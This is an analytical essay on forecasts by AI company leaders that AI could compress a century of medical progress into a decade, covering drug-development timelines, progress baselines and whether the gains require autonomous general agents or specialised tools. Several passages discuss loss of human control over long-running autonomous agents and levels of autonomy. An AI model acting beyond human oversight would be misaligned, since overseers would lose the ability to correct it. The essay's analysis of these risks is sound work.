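# Forecasts of a century of scientific progress in a decade, and whether they depend on general AI agents

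## The forecasts and the background needed to judge them

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century", meaning that medicine would advance about as far in those years as human researchers alone would have taken it by 2100. He suggested that by the end of those 5 to 10 years, doctors could prevent or cure most of the diseases that kill people today, and people might live twice as long. Leaders of other AI companies have made similar forecasts, but Amodei gives the fullest argument for his.

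The 5 to 10 years begin once "powerful AI" exists, Amodei's term for a system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields and works without supervision for days or weeks, in millions of copies. In 2024 he thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. If it arrived in 2026, the compressed century would end between 2031 and 2036. He also warned that his list of expected cures was "not based on any rigorous methodology" and would almost certainly be wrong in its details.

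### What other AI leaders have forecast

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has been more willing to predict when advanced AI will arrive than when it will produce medical advances. In his September 2024 blog post "The Intelligence Age", he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might arrive "in a few thousand days", as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Three thousand days is a little over eight years. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*, Altman said it could take longer, and expected AI to help with healthcare soon and eventually to make scientific discoveries on its own.

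By June 2025 the dates had come closer. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expected systems that "can figure out novel insights" in 2026, and said people would soon go from admiring AI's diagnoses to wondering when it would develop the cures. He named no disease and gave no date for a cure. He also imagined "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", but was writing about research on AI itself, where better algorithms and chips help to produce still better ones. He did not apply the figure to biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

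Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested at the Indian Institute of Science that AI could cut the time needed to develop a medicine from the usual ten years or so to months or even weeks, as Ramesh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*. His evidence was AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins. He conceded that knowing a protein's shape is only one part of the work, since researchers must still establish that a compound does what they want and causes no serious harm. Faster drug development would not by itself mean that most diseases will soon have a cure, because researchers must still work out what causes each one.

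Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set the nearest deadline. At a Wall Street Journal technology event in November 2026, he promised "real significant strides" in biology, health and the curing of diseases within 12 to 18 months, so by May 2028 at the latest. He added that death "becoming a choice" was possible, without saying when. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) reported the remarks with open disbelief, noting that people have promised imminent breakthroughs ever since ChatGPT came out. The forecast is also vague, because a single good trial result might count as "strides".

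OpenAI's policy paper, *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (April 2026), is much more cautious than the company's president and gives no date for any cure. OpenAI describes clinical trials as "the real bottleneck" and warns that faster discovery will stall if the United States lacks the physical capacity to test what the models produce. Many of the doctors who find the forecasts absurd agree with OpenAI on that point.

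### How Amodei's wording changed

Amodei has restated the forecast several times since 2024, and the versions differ in important ways. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI working with the best scientists might make medical progress ten times faster, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026). He still spoke of AI helping to find cures for most cancers and preventing Alzheimer's.

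In August 2026, Amodei wrote on X that most people now find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, and that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote in the post, which Constantin (2026) covered in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. An OpenAI employee replied that even this might not be enough, because drug companies constantly deliver medical advances and the public trusts them less than almost any other industry.

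A month later, in a personal article, he repeated his belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, 凤凰网 reported. The 5 to 10 years now seemed to start from the present. In a video that Anthropic released for prospective shareholders on 10 November 2026, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as Constantin (2026) recounted in *Can AI cure cancer?*. In a milder letter to investors, Anthropic's seven founders wrote that AI would "potentially" cure such diseases, and named no year.

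The date in the video may not be new. If powerful AI arrived in 2026, the earliest year Amodei had named, 5 to 10 years later would be 2031 to 2036, which fits "less than a decade." But he left out the condition that powerful AI must arrive first, so an investor who had never read the essay would not have known about it.

EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that the goals had also grown. In 2024, Amodei had written that a fall of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases seemed possible, though some rare and difficult cancers would probably persist. He expected medicine to prevent Alzheimer's but doubted that it could easily reverse existing damage. He included heart disease only in a catch-all group of conditions for which he expected better treatment. He guessed that most mental illness is curable, but noted that he is not an expert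 in psychiatric disease. Calling all four "relics" goes further. A disease becomes a relic when hardly anyone has it any more, which requires a treatment that passes its trials and reaches nearly everyone who needs it.

Nine days after the video, on the day the shares began trading, Amodei restored the qualifications. He said that sufficiently powerful AI, working alongside people, could compress a century of progress into a decade, but added, "At this point, all we have are early results." He also said that experiments and clinical trials would still take time (Open Magazine, *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, 2026). This is close to his 2024 position, which is the most worth testing because it is the only version he has argued for in detail.

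Dario Amodei made the boldest version of the forecast while pitching Anthropic's shares to investors. The sale ended in an $81 billion debut, according to Singh (2026) in *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*. The biotech executive Rami Elghandour said that using such a claim to sell shares reeked "of desperation", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, whom a US jury convicted of defrauding investors.

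Amodei had anticipated this criticism. In 2024 he explained that Anthropic seldom talked about the benefits of AI partly because companies that do so "can come off like propagandists", and he thought it "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting what one sells. His financial interest is a reason to check the forecast carefully, but it does not settle whether the forecast is right. The doctors who objected in November mostly argued instead about how long it takes to test a treatment. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called cures for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years impossible. Other medical critics granted that AI could do a lot for research on these diseases, but pointed out that long-term trials take years.

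### How a medicine is made

Developing a drug usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body that plays a part in a disease and that a drug might block or stimulate. Most targets are proteins. Finding a good one requires some understanding of what causes the disease, which is why drugs for Alzheimer's have been so hard to develop. Chemists then look for a compound that acts on the target. They may screen very large collections of molecules or design one from scratch, and they adjust the best candidates until they bind tightly to the target, last long enough in the blood and do not affect other proteins.

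Researchers next run preclinical tests, in cells and then in animals, to get a first idea of whether the compound works and at what dose it becomes poisonous. Many drugs that cure a disease in mice fail in patients, so a good result in mice is weak evidence about people.

Trials in people normally have three phases:

- **Phase 1** looks for a safe dose, typically in a few dozen volunteers, who are often healthy.
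- **Phase 2** involves up to a few hundred patients and gives the first real indication that the drug helps.
- **Phase 3** compares the drug with a placebo or with the standard treatment, in hundreds or thousands of patients whom the researchers assign to one group or the other at random.

If the results hold up, the company submits them to a regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA), which decides whether the benefits justify the risks.

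A new drug takes 12 to 15 years to go from research to approval, according to figures that OpenAI collected. The part that involves human subjects takes a median of 8.3 years. Of the drugs that enter phase 1, 7.9% are approved. The FDA has cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, so official review is a smaller part of the delay than people tend to assume. But trials have become longer, averaging 83.1 months between 2008 and 2013 and 89.8 months between 2014 and 2018.

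Better research tools have not so far made drugs cheaper to develop. Reading DNA has become about a billion times more efficient, yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen roughly 80-fold since 1950. Researchers call this decline Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of Moore's law, which describes the long, steady improvement of computer chips. The decline makes it harder to argue that better tools for early research will lead to more medicines.

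The November video's forecast of "less than a decade" means before November 2036. At today's median pace, a drug approved by then would have to enter its first human trial by about the summer of 2028, even if AI made all the earlier work instantaneous. OpenAI cites an estimate that AI tools could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20%. A cut of that size would move the deadline to early 2030. Amodei argues that most drugs need long trials because they barely work, and that a drug with a large and obvious effect gets through much faster. He notes that the mRNA vaccines against COVID won approval in nine months. If he is right, the median is a poor guide to the medicines he has in mind, but they would still have to exist very soon.

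So far AI has mostly saved time at the early stages. The company Insilico Medicine reported going from a search for a target in a lung-scarring disease to a candidate ready for preclinical tests in 18 months, and it later brought a drug that AI had discovered and designed into phase 1 in under 30 months. As of mid-2025, however, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had passed phase 3. Anthropic started drug discovery programmes in 2026, some of them for rare childhood diseases such as forms of muscular dystrophy, and Ramesh reported in November that most of this work was still preclinical. The company has also bought several biotech start-ups and opened a laboratory in San Francisco (박 2026, *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"*), which suggests that it does not expect to find cures by computation alone.

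### Tools, agents and the question

The forecasts tend to use the general term "AI", which covers systems that work in very different ways. A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, learns from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise research and write code. A specialised tool does one kind of task (AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures), and people decide when to use it and what to do with the result. A general agent works across many fields and carries out long tasks by choosing the intermediate steps itself. Today's general agents are usually built around a language model.

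Amodei's forecast is about general agents. He wrote in 2024 that people most often misunderstand his view by picturing AI as a tool for analysing data, when he meant a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs them and invents new methods. Yet his best example of success was AlphaFold, which he acknowledged is a narrow tool. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, has given a reason to doubt that AI can do the whole job by itself. He told the Wall Street Journal that Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on a database of 10,000 compounds, and that none had independently produced a working drug. An executive's remark in an interview is weak evidence, and it doesn't show much about what Vertex's own chemists could do with the same systems.

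It matters for safety as well as for medicine which of the promised benefits depend on general agents. Amodei said on the day of the share listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems "will remain under human control". Losing control is a far more pressing worry with an agent that pursues its own plans for weeks than with a program that predicts the shape of a protein. If scientists could produce most of the promised cures with specialised tools, patients would not have to wait until autonomous agents were safe.

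## What it means to compress a century of progress

To check a forecast of compressed progress, a reader needs to know how many times faster progress will be, when the period starts, what the baseline is, and what counts as progress. Amodei's multiplier is ten, since 50 years of progress in 5 years and 100 years in 10 are both a tenfold rate. Mixing the ends of his ranges would give anything from fivefold (50 years in 10) to twentyfold (100 years in 5), but he writes that AI could "at least 10x" the rate. The period starts when powerful AI exists, and the baseline is what human biologists would have achieved without it.

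He is less consistent about what counts as progress. He multiplies by ten the rate of major discoveries, mostly new ways of measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He estimates that biologists make about one a year and that these discoveries together arguably account for more than half of all progress in biology. At ten times that rate, biologists would make 50 to 100 in 5 to 10 years. But most of the benefits he lists are cures and longer lives, which come well after the discoveries behind them.

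### Discoveries, treatments and health

CRISPR shows how long a discovery can take to affect a population's health. The gene-editing method borrows from a bacterial immune system that biologists have known about since the 1980s, and Amodei points out that they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier demonstrated the method in 2012. The FDA approved the first CRISPR therapy, for the inherited blood disorder sickle cell disease, 11 years later, in late 2023, according to OpenAI. Three years after the approval, a therapy for a single inherited disease can hardly have changed the death rate of any large country.

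The delay between method and treatment can be much shorter. In early 2025, a team developed a personalised CRISPR therapy for one infant in six months. But they adapted an existing method and did not have to show that the therapy would work in a large group of patients. Getting a treatment to everyone who needs it can take the longest. Smallpox disappeared in the 1970s, about 180 years after Edward Jenner tested his vaccine.

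Amodei expects the next medical advances to spread much faster. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. Researchers are supposed to make the discoveries and test the treatments in that same period, so a cure approved in the eighth year would have two years left to spread.

AI leaders have promised progress at different stages, often without saying which they mean:

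| Forecast | What it promises | Stage | Counting from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 essay | Ten times as many major discoveries, most cancer eliminated, lifespan doubled | All three | Arrival of powerful AI |
| Amodei, November 2026 video | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness become "relics" | Population health | November 2026 |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI systems that find "novel insights" in 2026 | Discoveries | June 2025 |
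| Hassabis, 2026 | A new medicine in months or weeks | Treatments | No date |
| Brockman, November 2026 | "Real significant strides" within 18 months | Unclear | November 2026 |

Hassabis suggests that developing a medicine could take a few months instead of ten years, which would be more than ten times faster. But companies could develop each medicine faster without developing more of them.

### How much humans would have achieved anyway

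Amodei suggests three ways to estimate what people would do unaided in the next 100 years: look at what they did in the 20th century, extrapolate from the first two decades of the 21st, or imagine the effect of "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts". (CAR-T is a treatment in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer.) These methods should give similar answers if medicine advances steadily, but drug development has not advanced steadily.

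Eroom's law, the long decline in the number of new drugs per dollar of research, makes the biggest difference to how much progress a century would contain. OpenAI reports that the cost of developing a drug doubles roughly every nine years. If that continued for a century and spending only kept pace with inflation, the century would yield about as many new drugs as 13 years at today's rate. AI could then compress the century into a decade by raising today's drug output by 30%, which is much less than Amodei has in mind. Companies could keep output steady by spending more, as they have in the past, but they would have to raise spending by about 8% a year above inflation, reaching some 2,200 times today's level after 100 years.

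The number of drugs is a crude measure of progress, because a vaccine that wipes out a disease counts the same as a cancer drug that adds two months of life. Some of the 20th century's best discoveries may be hard to match. Nearly two-thirds of the antibiotic classes doctors use today date from the 1940s to the 1960s. If the easiest discoveries came first, the next century of progress would amount to less than the 20th century's, which Amodei uses to estimate it.

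His figures for cancer have a similar problem. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and concludes that human science is on track to eliminate most cancer this century. That pace would cut death rates by 87% over 100 years, but the 95% fall he thinks possible would take 148 years. Over 50 years, the lower end of his range, death rates would fall by 64%.

The choice of baseline matters most for the forecast of a doubled lifespan. Amodei observes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, and calls another doubling, to 150, "on trend". The same rise can equally be described as a gain of 35 years, and another 35 would bring life expectancy to 110. *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That's Good* (2026), a post on the blog Economics from the Top Down, extrapolates from global life expectancy, which rose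 by about three months per year in the 20th century. At that pace it would reach 91 by 2100 and pass 150 only in the middle of the 24th century, so AI would have to compress about three centuries of progress to reach 150. The blogger thinks a life expectancy of 150 is almost certainly a fantasy.

Even three months a year may be too much to expect. Much of the earlier gain came from saving the young, and few young people now die in rich countries. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* forecasts that life expectancy will rise 37% to 52% more slowly from one birth year to the next for people born between 1939 and 2000 than it did for those born between 1900 and 1938. The researchers still found a marked slowdown when they doubled the forecast improvements in death rates.

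On the other hand, experts have been too pessimistic about this before. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* recounts that many believed in the 1960s that death rates had little further to fall, just before advances against heart disease lowered them substantially. People have also repeatedly outlived the maximum ages researchers proposed. In a footnote, Amodei accepts that slowing ageing is biologically very different from curing disease, but argues that smooth trends always come from adding up very different components, so human scientists would probably have found some way to continue this one.

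He stated the condition more plainly at Davos in January 2025, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025). If you believe that people would need 100 years to double the average lifespan, he said, then doing it in 5 to 10 with AI is "not at all crazy". The reasoning is sound, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that people would have doubled it in 100 years without AI, since ten times a slow rate is still fairly slow.

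### Why ten times and not a hundred

Amodei gives two reasons for not predicting a hundredfold speedup. Some discoveries depend on tools or knowledge from earlier ones. Experiments also take time, and researchers have to repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. He writes that fitting 100 years of progress into one would require getting a lot right on the first attempt, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and expensive laboratories.

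Yet Amodei is "open to" the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which would be 100 to 200 times the normal rate, though he is very sceptical of 100 years in one. The difference is how long researchers have. Suppose a discovery takes five successive year-long rounds of experiments on mice. Nobody could make that discovery in one year, but thousands of teams could pursue thousands of different discoveries over five years. Amodei thinks that many major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent enough for this. His two reasons therefore limit how soon results can arrive much more than how many there can be. He calls the figure of ten a guess, and does not derive it from the length of experiments or the number of repetitions.

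### Forethought's century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses almost the same phrase for something much broader. It argues that AI will probably drive "a century in a decade" of technological progress across the whole economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure progress by total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. In their baseline century, the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, about the average since 1930, and productivity grows by 1.25% a year. After 100 years, productivity would be about three and a half times as high. Reaching that level in ten years would take growth of about 13% a year.

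They also calculate how much extra research this would require. In their model, technology grows at a rate proportional to S^0.75 / A^2.4, where S is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent 0.75 means that doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 68%, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Dividing by A^2.4 accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances.

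Making progress ten times faster overnight would take about 21.5 times as much research effort, because 21.5^0.75 is roughly 10. Keeping up that pace as ideas became harder to find would then require effort to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, multiplying effort by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply far more than that. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, enough for over 300 years of progress if research required only thinking. They concede that experiments and equipment would slow progress, but still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. In a footnote, they try a different model, in which extra researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. The same ten-million-fold increase then makes progress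 only about 13 times faster, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They write that when this is included, the case "no longer seems clear".

Their forecast could come true even if Amodei's did not. They say the world could make a century of progress in a decade without any advance in medicine, if mathematics, computing and similar fields advanced enough, and they expect drug development to speed up less than those fields. The decade they forecast begins soon after AI matches human researchers, though they allow for a delay of a few years before the extra research has any effect.

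MacAskill and Moorhouse's baseline also has a problem, because the number of researchers cannot grow by 4% a year forever. They acknowledge that population growth, which is about 1% a year and falling, ultimately limits it. By their formula, 1% growth in researchers would eventually sustain productivity growth of only 0.3% a year, or about 37% over a century. They therefore measure AI against a century of progress that people might well not achieve by themselves.

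### How anyone could tell

Faster discovery should be visible first. Amodei estimates that biologists would make about 5 major discoveries in five years without powerful AI and about 50 with it. That difference is large enough to be clear even if people disagree considerably about which discoveries count as major. It might still take time to recognise, since biologists knew about CRISPR for decades before anyone realised how it could be used.

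One could measure progress in treatments by counting the new drugs that regulators approve each year and checking how much they help patients. The number of drugs per dollar would be a weaker test. If the cost per drug doubles every nine years, it rises tenfold in about 30 years, so a tenfold improvement would only return productivity to its 1990s level.

Cancer deaths are a clear test of population health because many countries publish the figures every year. At the present pace, the death rate would fall by about 10% in five years and 18% in ten. If a century of that trend took a decade, it would fall by 64% in five years and 87% in ten. An early drop might be due more to drugs developed before powerful AI arrived than to AI itself, but those drugs would be unlikely to lower the death rate that much.

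A doubled lifespan would be much harder to confirm, and Amodei admits that medicine might achieve it within the 5 to 10 years without anyone being able to tell. A 70-year-old who began treatment in 2030 would not turn 150 until 2110. Until then, doctors would have to rely on biomarkers, which are measurements in blood or tissue that show how fast someone is ageing. He guesses that reliable biomarkers may be the most important thing the field still needs.

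All of these tests need an agreed starting date. If cancer deaths are still falling by 2% a year in 2036, Amodei could reply that powerful AI arrived late or has not arrived. To rule that out, he would have to say in advance which AI system starts the count.

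## The AI the forecast assumes, and how a tool differs from an agent

Amodei's forecast assumes powerful AI, which his essay describes as having six properties: expertise across many fields, every interface a remote worker has, the ability to spend days or weeks on a task, control of laboratory equipment, millions of fast copies, and cooperation among those copies. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He was still using the phrase in January 2026, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

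Any working biologist already has four of the six properties. Biologists use computers, stay with a problem for weeks, operate laboratory equipment and work in teams. They lack top-level expertise outside their own field and a million copies of themselves thinking at ten times normal speed.

### What each property would add to a biology project

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which genes help tumour cells survive a drug. The researchers switch off a different gene in each batch of cells, add the drug, wait two weeks and see which batches die. They then have to work out why those genes matter and whether a second drug could block them.

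With expertise across fields, one system could choose the genes, write the software that analyses the results, check the statistics and propose the second drug. Few people can do all of that. Kimmel (2026) notes in *The new era of predictive biology* that knowing someone is a biologist tells you little about their skills, because one biologist may study elephant herds and another the structure of molecules. A system that knew every subfield might spot connections that specialists miss. But Amodei's property combines two different abilities, being better than the best human in a field and being good at many fields.

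Powerful AI can use text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, so it could order the cells and chemicals, look at the microscope images and give the technicians instructions without a person relaying messages. An AI without these interfaces can only make suggestions, and someone has to act on each one and report back.

Powerful AI can also take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when it needs to. In the tumour project, it could start the experiment, notice on the third day that the untreated cells were dying too, find the contaminated batch and begin again. Amodei does not say whether he means the time a task would take a person or the time it would take the AI. An AI that thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a human could do ten weeks to nearly two years of human thinking in a week, though in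 this project it would spend most of the fortnight waiting for cells.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei cited METR's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Newer models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Reliability matters at least as much as length. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that could replace people, Aguirre (2025) points out that an AI must be about 97% reliable at each step of a 20-step task to succeed even half the time. At the same reliability, it would complete a 100-step task only about 5% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its errors.

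If the AI controlled laboratory equipment, it could act on what it learned overnight without waiting for a technician. Amodei doesn't think it needs robots for this, because it could tell people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, distinguish these situations, calling an environment "mediated" if an AI can affect the world only through people and "physical" if it can handle objects directly. People in a mediated environment can refuse an instruction or ask about its purpose.

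Amodei expects millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. A million copies would do as much thinking as 10 million to 100 million people. In 2026, he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate. In the tumour project, a separate copy could read everything biologists have published about each of the roughly 20,000 human genes, but none of the copies could make the cells grow faster.

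If the copies could cooperate, they could also divide up one large project. James Zou, a professor of biomedical data science at Stanford, has tried this on a small scale. His Virtual Lab, the subject of The Cognitive Revolution's *Breakthroughs in AI for Biology*, is a team of AI researchers, including an AI professor, that works with minimal human oversight. Amodei suggests that developers might train some groups of copies further in particular tasks, so even his country of geniuses might have specialists.

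### Why Amodei insists on a "virtual biologist"

Many biologists doubt that AI can do much for their field, because they think it can analyse data better but can't produce more data or improve its quality. Amodei agrees that biologists lack clean data, but replies that his virtual biologist "performs all the tasks biologists do", including the experiments that produce the data. If the tumour results were ambiguous, a program for analysing data could only report the ambiguity. A biologist or Amodei's AI would repeat the experiment with better controls or invent a more precise measurement.

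This is a good answer to the objection about data, but it does not show that the AI has to be an agent. AI could contribute to the whole research process without deciding what to do next. For example, a biologist could use one program to design the experiment, another to control the robot and a third to interpret the results, while making every important decision personally.

Some of Amodei's examples fit this arrangement. In a footnote, he suggests AI could help researchers learn more from a first round of experiments, so the second can focus on the most important questions. A program that ranks possible experiments could do that and leave the choice to a person. In another footnote, he lists discoveries AI might make possible, starting with better computational tools like AlphaFold. He imagines a general AI speeding up the creation of such tools, but once they existed, biologists could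 use them without it.

Amodei compares AI to the head of a laboratory, who does more than a chatbot that suggests an experiment when asked. The head of a laboratory decides what the group will work on, follows the results for months and changes the plan when they disappoint. Amodei wants AI to "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do", and the word "direct" commits his forecast to agents. He believes that AI can truly accelerate biology only by speeding up the whole process, and if people made all the decisions between experiments, that part of the work would still go at human speed.

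### What counts as an agent

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that "AI agent" still has no standard definition. Researchers may use the term for a system that uses software tools, one that pursues a goal through many steps, or one that adapts over time. Leading companies also define it differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which could include a robot that tests chemical reactions all night. Anthropic's definition covers only systems in which language models direct their own work and use of tools, so it would exclude the robot if an ordinary optimisation program controlled it.

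Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions from computer science, which differ even more. The broadest covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, which would make a thermostat an agent. Another requires an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda". Powerful AI might fail that test, because Amodei likens it to an employee who carries out assigned tasks. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) uses "directed" autonomy to mean how much a system can accomplish once someone has told it to act on its own. The medical forecast requires this kind of autonomy but does not depend on AI choosing its own purposes.

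It is more useful to ask how much a system has of each of four properties:

- **Skill** is how well it performs a task.
- **Breadth** is how many kinds of task it can do.
- **Autonomy** is how much it decides and does between one human instruction and the next.
- **Scale** is how many copies of it can run, and how fast.

Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses" combines all four properties. "Genius" implies skill, "country" implies large numbers, and he describes the geniuses as knowing most fields and working unsupervised.

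Aguirre makes a similar division, into autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high levels of all three, and proposes that AGI, normally short for artificial general intelligence, stand for "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". His examples show that a system can have one or two of these properties without the rest. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially intelligent. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a highly capable chatbot can be general and intelligent while hardly acting on its own. Aguirre regards speed and copying as extra advantages AI would have over people, but a forecast of how much research gets done in ten years needs to treat scale separately.

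Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of real systems, on scales from 0 to 5, also show that one system can be more autonomous than another but less general. They give a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, and ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the chatbot is long out of date, but few people would dispute that the car does more by itself and the chatbot can discuss more subjects. A system can also be skilled without being general. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes superbly, and by Aguirre's figures it used a hundred-thousandth as much computation as the language model GPT-4.

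Unlike the other properties, autonomy can be changed without changing the underlying model. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe it as a design decision and define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A biologist acting as operator would plan the tumour project and ask the AI for help with particular steps. If the biologist were a consultant instead, the same AI would plan and carry out the project, asking the biologist for expert advice. The AI Amodei describes, which works for weeks like an employee but asks for clarification, is close to this middle level, so his forecast doesn't require an AI that nobody supervises.

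Aguirre warns that pushing any one of his three properties very far tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build an extremely capable general system that nobody could easily make autonomous. This matters a lot for safety, since a laboratory might buy a system as an assistant and later let it run by itself. It has less bearing on whether medicine needs autonomy, because biologists could still get the cures using the system as an assistant.

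### Five hard cases

A chemist who uses a structure predictor enters a protein's sequence, receives a predicted shape and decides whether to believe it. The program makes no decisions about the research. BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target, automates more of the work, but one participant in Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* said that users still need extensive testing and "a lot of research taste". Another participant said that before BindCraft, researchers generated hundreds of thousands of random peptides (short relatives of proteins), had AlphaFold predict how each would fit the target, and kept those with the best scores. This process was large in scale but not autonomous, because people had chosen the target, the procedure and the test in advance.

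A chatbot that only answers questions has breadth, and its answers may be excellent. TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI* quotes Aguirre as saying in 2025 that most AI systems "sit there until you ask them to do something". The best models now work as agents too, but a laboratory can still choose to use one only for questions. If a biologist asked the chatbot what to do every morning and always did it without thinking, the chatbot would in effect be directing the research, even though it received a new instruction each day. Counting instructions is therefore an imperfect way to measure autonomy, because it also matters whether the human is really making the decisions.

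A robot laboratory that optimises one reaction raises the opposite problem. A chemist sets a goal, such as the highest yield, and limits on temperature and concentration. The robot mixes the ingredients, an instrument measures the result, and a program uses it to pick the next conditions. This might continue without human help for weeks, as long as any task Amodei mentions. But the program can only adjust the settings it has, and cannot switch to another reaction if this one turns out to be pointless. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system's goal complexity separately from its autonomy. They give the Go-playing program AlphaGo 3 for autonomy but only 2 for goal complexity, because everything it does serves the single aim of winning.

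A general agent that runs specialised models has both breadth and autonomy. It might pick a protein, run a structure predictor on it, judge the prediction and order an experiment. Much of its skill would come from the predictor, so the fair comparison is with a biologist who has the same specialised models.

The last case is a human team that uses fifty specialised tools. Each tool is narrow, but the team can work on almost anything. Aguirre favours similar composite systems, in which people and ordinary software connect several AI components, none of them close to AGI. The team's weakness is its size, because somebody has to choose each tool, check its output and pass it on.

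| System | Skill | Breadth | Autonomy | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure predictor used by a chemist | Very high | One task | Almost none | Hundreds of thousands of runs |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | High in many fields | Wide | Low, if people judge its answers | Many copies, each needing a user |
| Robot laboratory optimising one reaction | High | One task | Long but tightly limited | As many as there are robots |
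| General agent running specialised models | High, partly borrowed from the models | Wide | High | Many copies, few laboratories |
| Human team with fifty specialised tools | High | Wide as a team | People decide | Limited by the number of people |

Of the five, only the agent running specialised models is a general agent. The structure predictor and the team's fifty programs are specialised tools. The chatbot is too broad to be a specialised tool and too passive to be an agent. The robot laboratory acts by itself but is far too narrow to be general. Asking whether medicine needs "tools or agents" therefore leaves out both the chatbot and the robot laboratory.

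### Breadth, autonomy and scale as separate questions

Tools and agents both need skill, so a need for skill doesn't show which one is required. Whether the promised benefits need general agents depends instead on whether one system has to know many fields, whether it has to choose its own next steps, and whether medicine needs millions of copies of it.

Aguirre writes that better nuclear physics does not require AI to be a nuclear physicist, because the world already has those, and that biologists likewise need powerful tools. Amodei would answer that the world has too few excellent biologists, and that they miss discoveries because nobody can connect everything the field already knows. If he is right, a system with very wide knowledge could be extremely valuable. But a chatbot that only answers questions could have that knowledge, so his argument supports breadth but does not settle whether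 the AI needs autonomy.

Amodei's best argument for autonomy may be scale. Suppose a million copies work at ten times human speed, and each asks a person one question per 40 hours' worth of human work. Each copy would then ask a question every four hours, and together they would ask 250,000 an hour. If an expert needed ten minutes to answer each one, about 42,000 experts would have to be on duty at all times, which is a lot but not impossible. If each copy asked after every hour's worth of human work, the number would rise to about 1.7 million. A very large AI workforce would therefore need considerable autonomy, though it could still consult people on the main decisions. A few thousand copies could work with much less autonomy.

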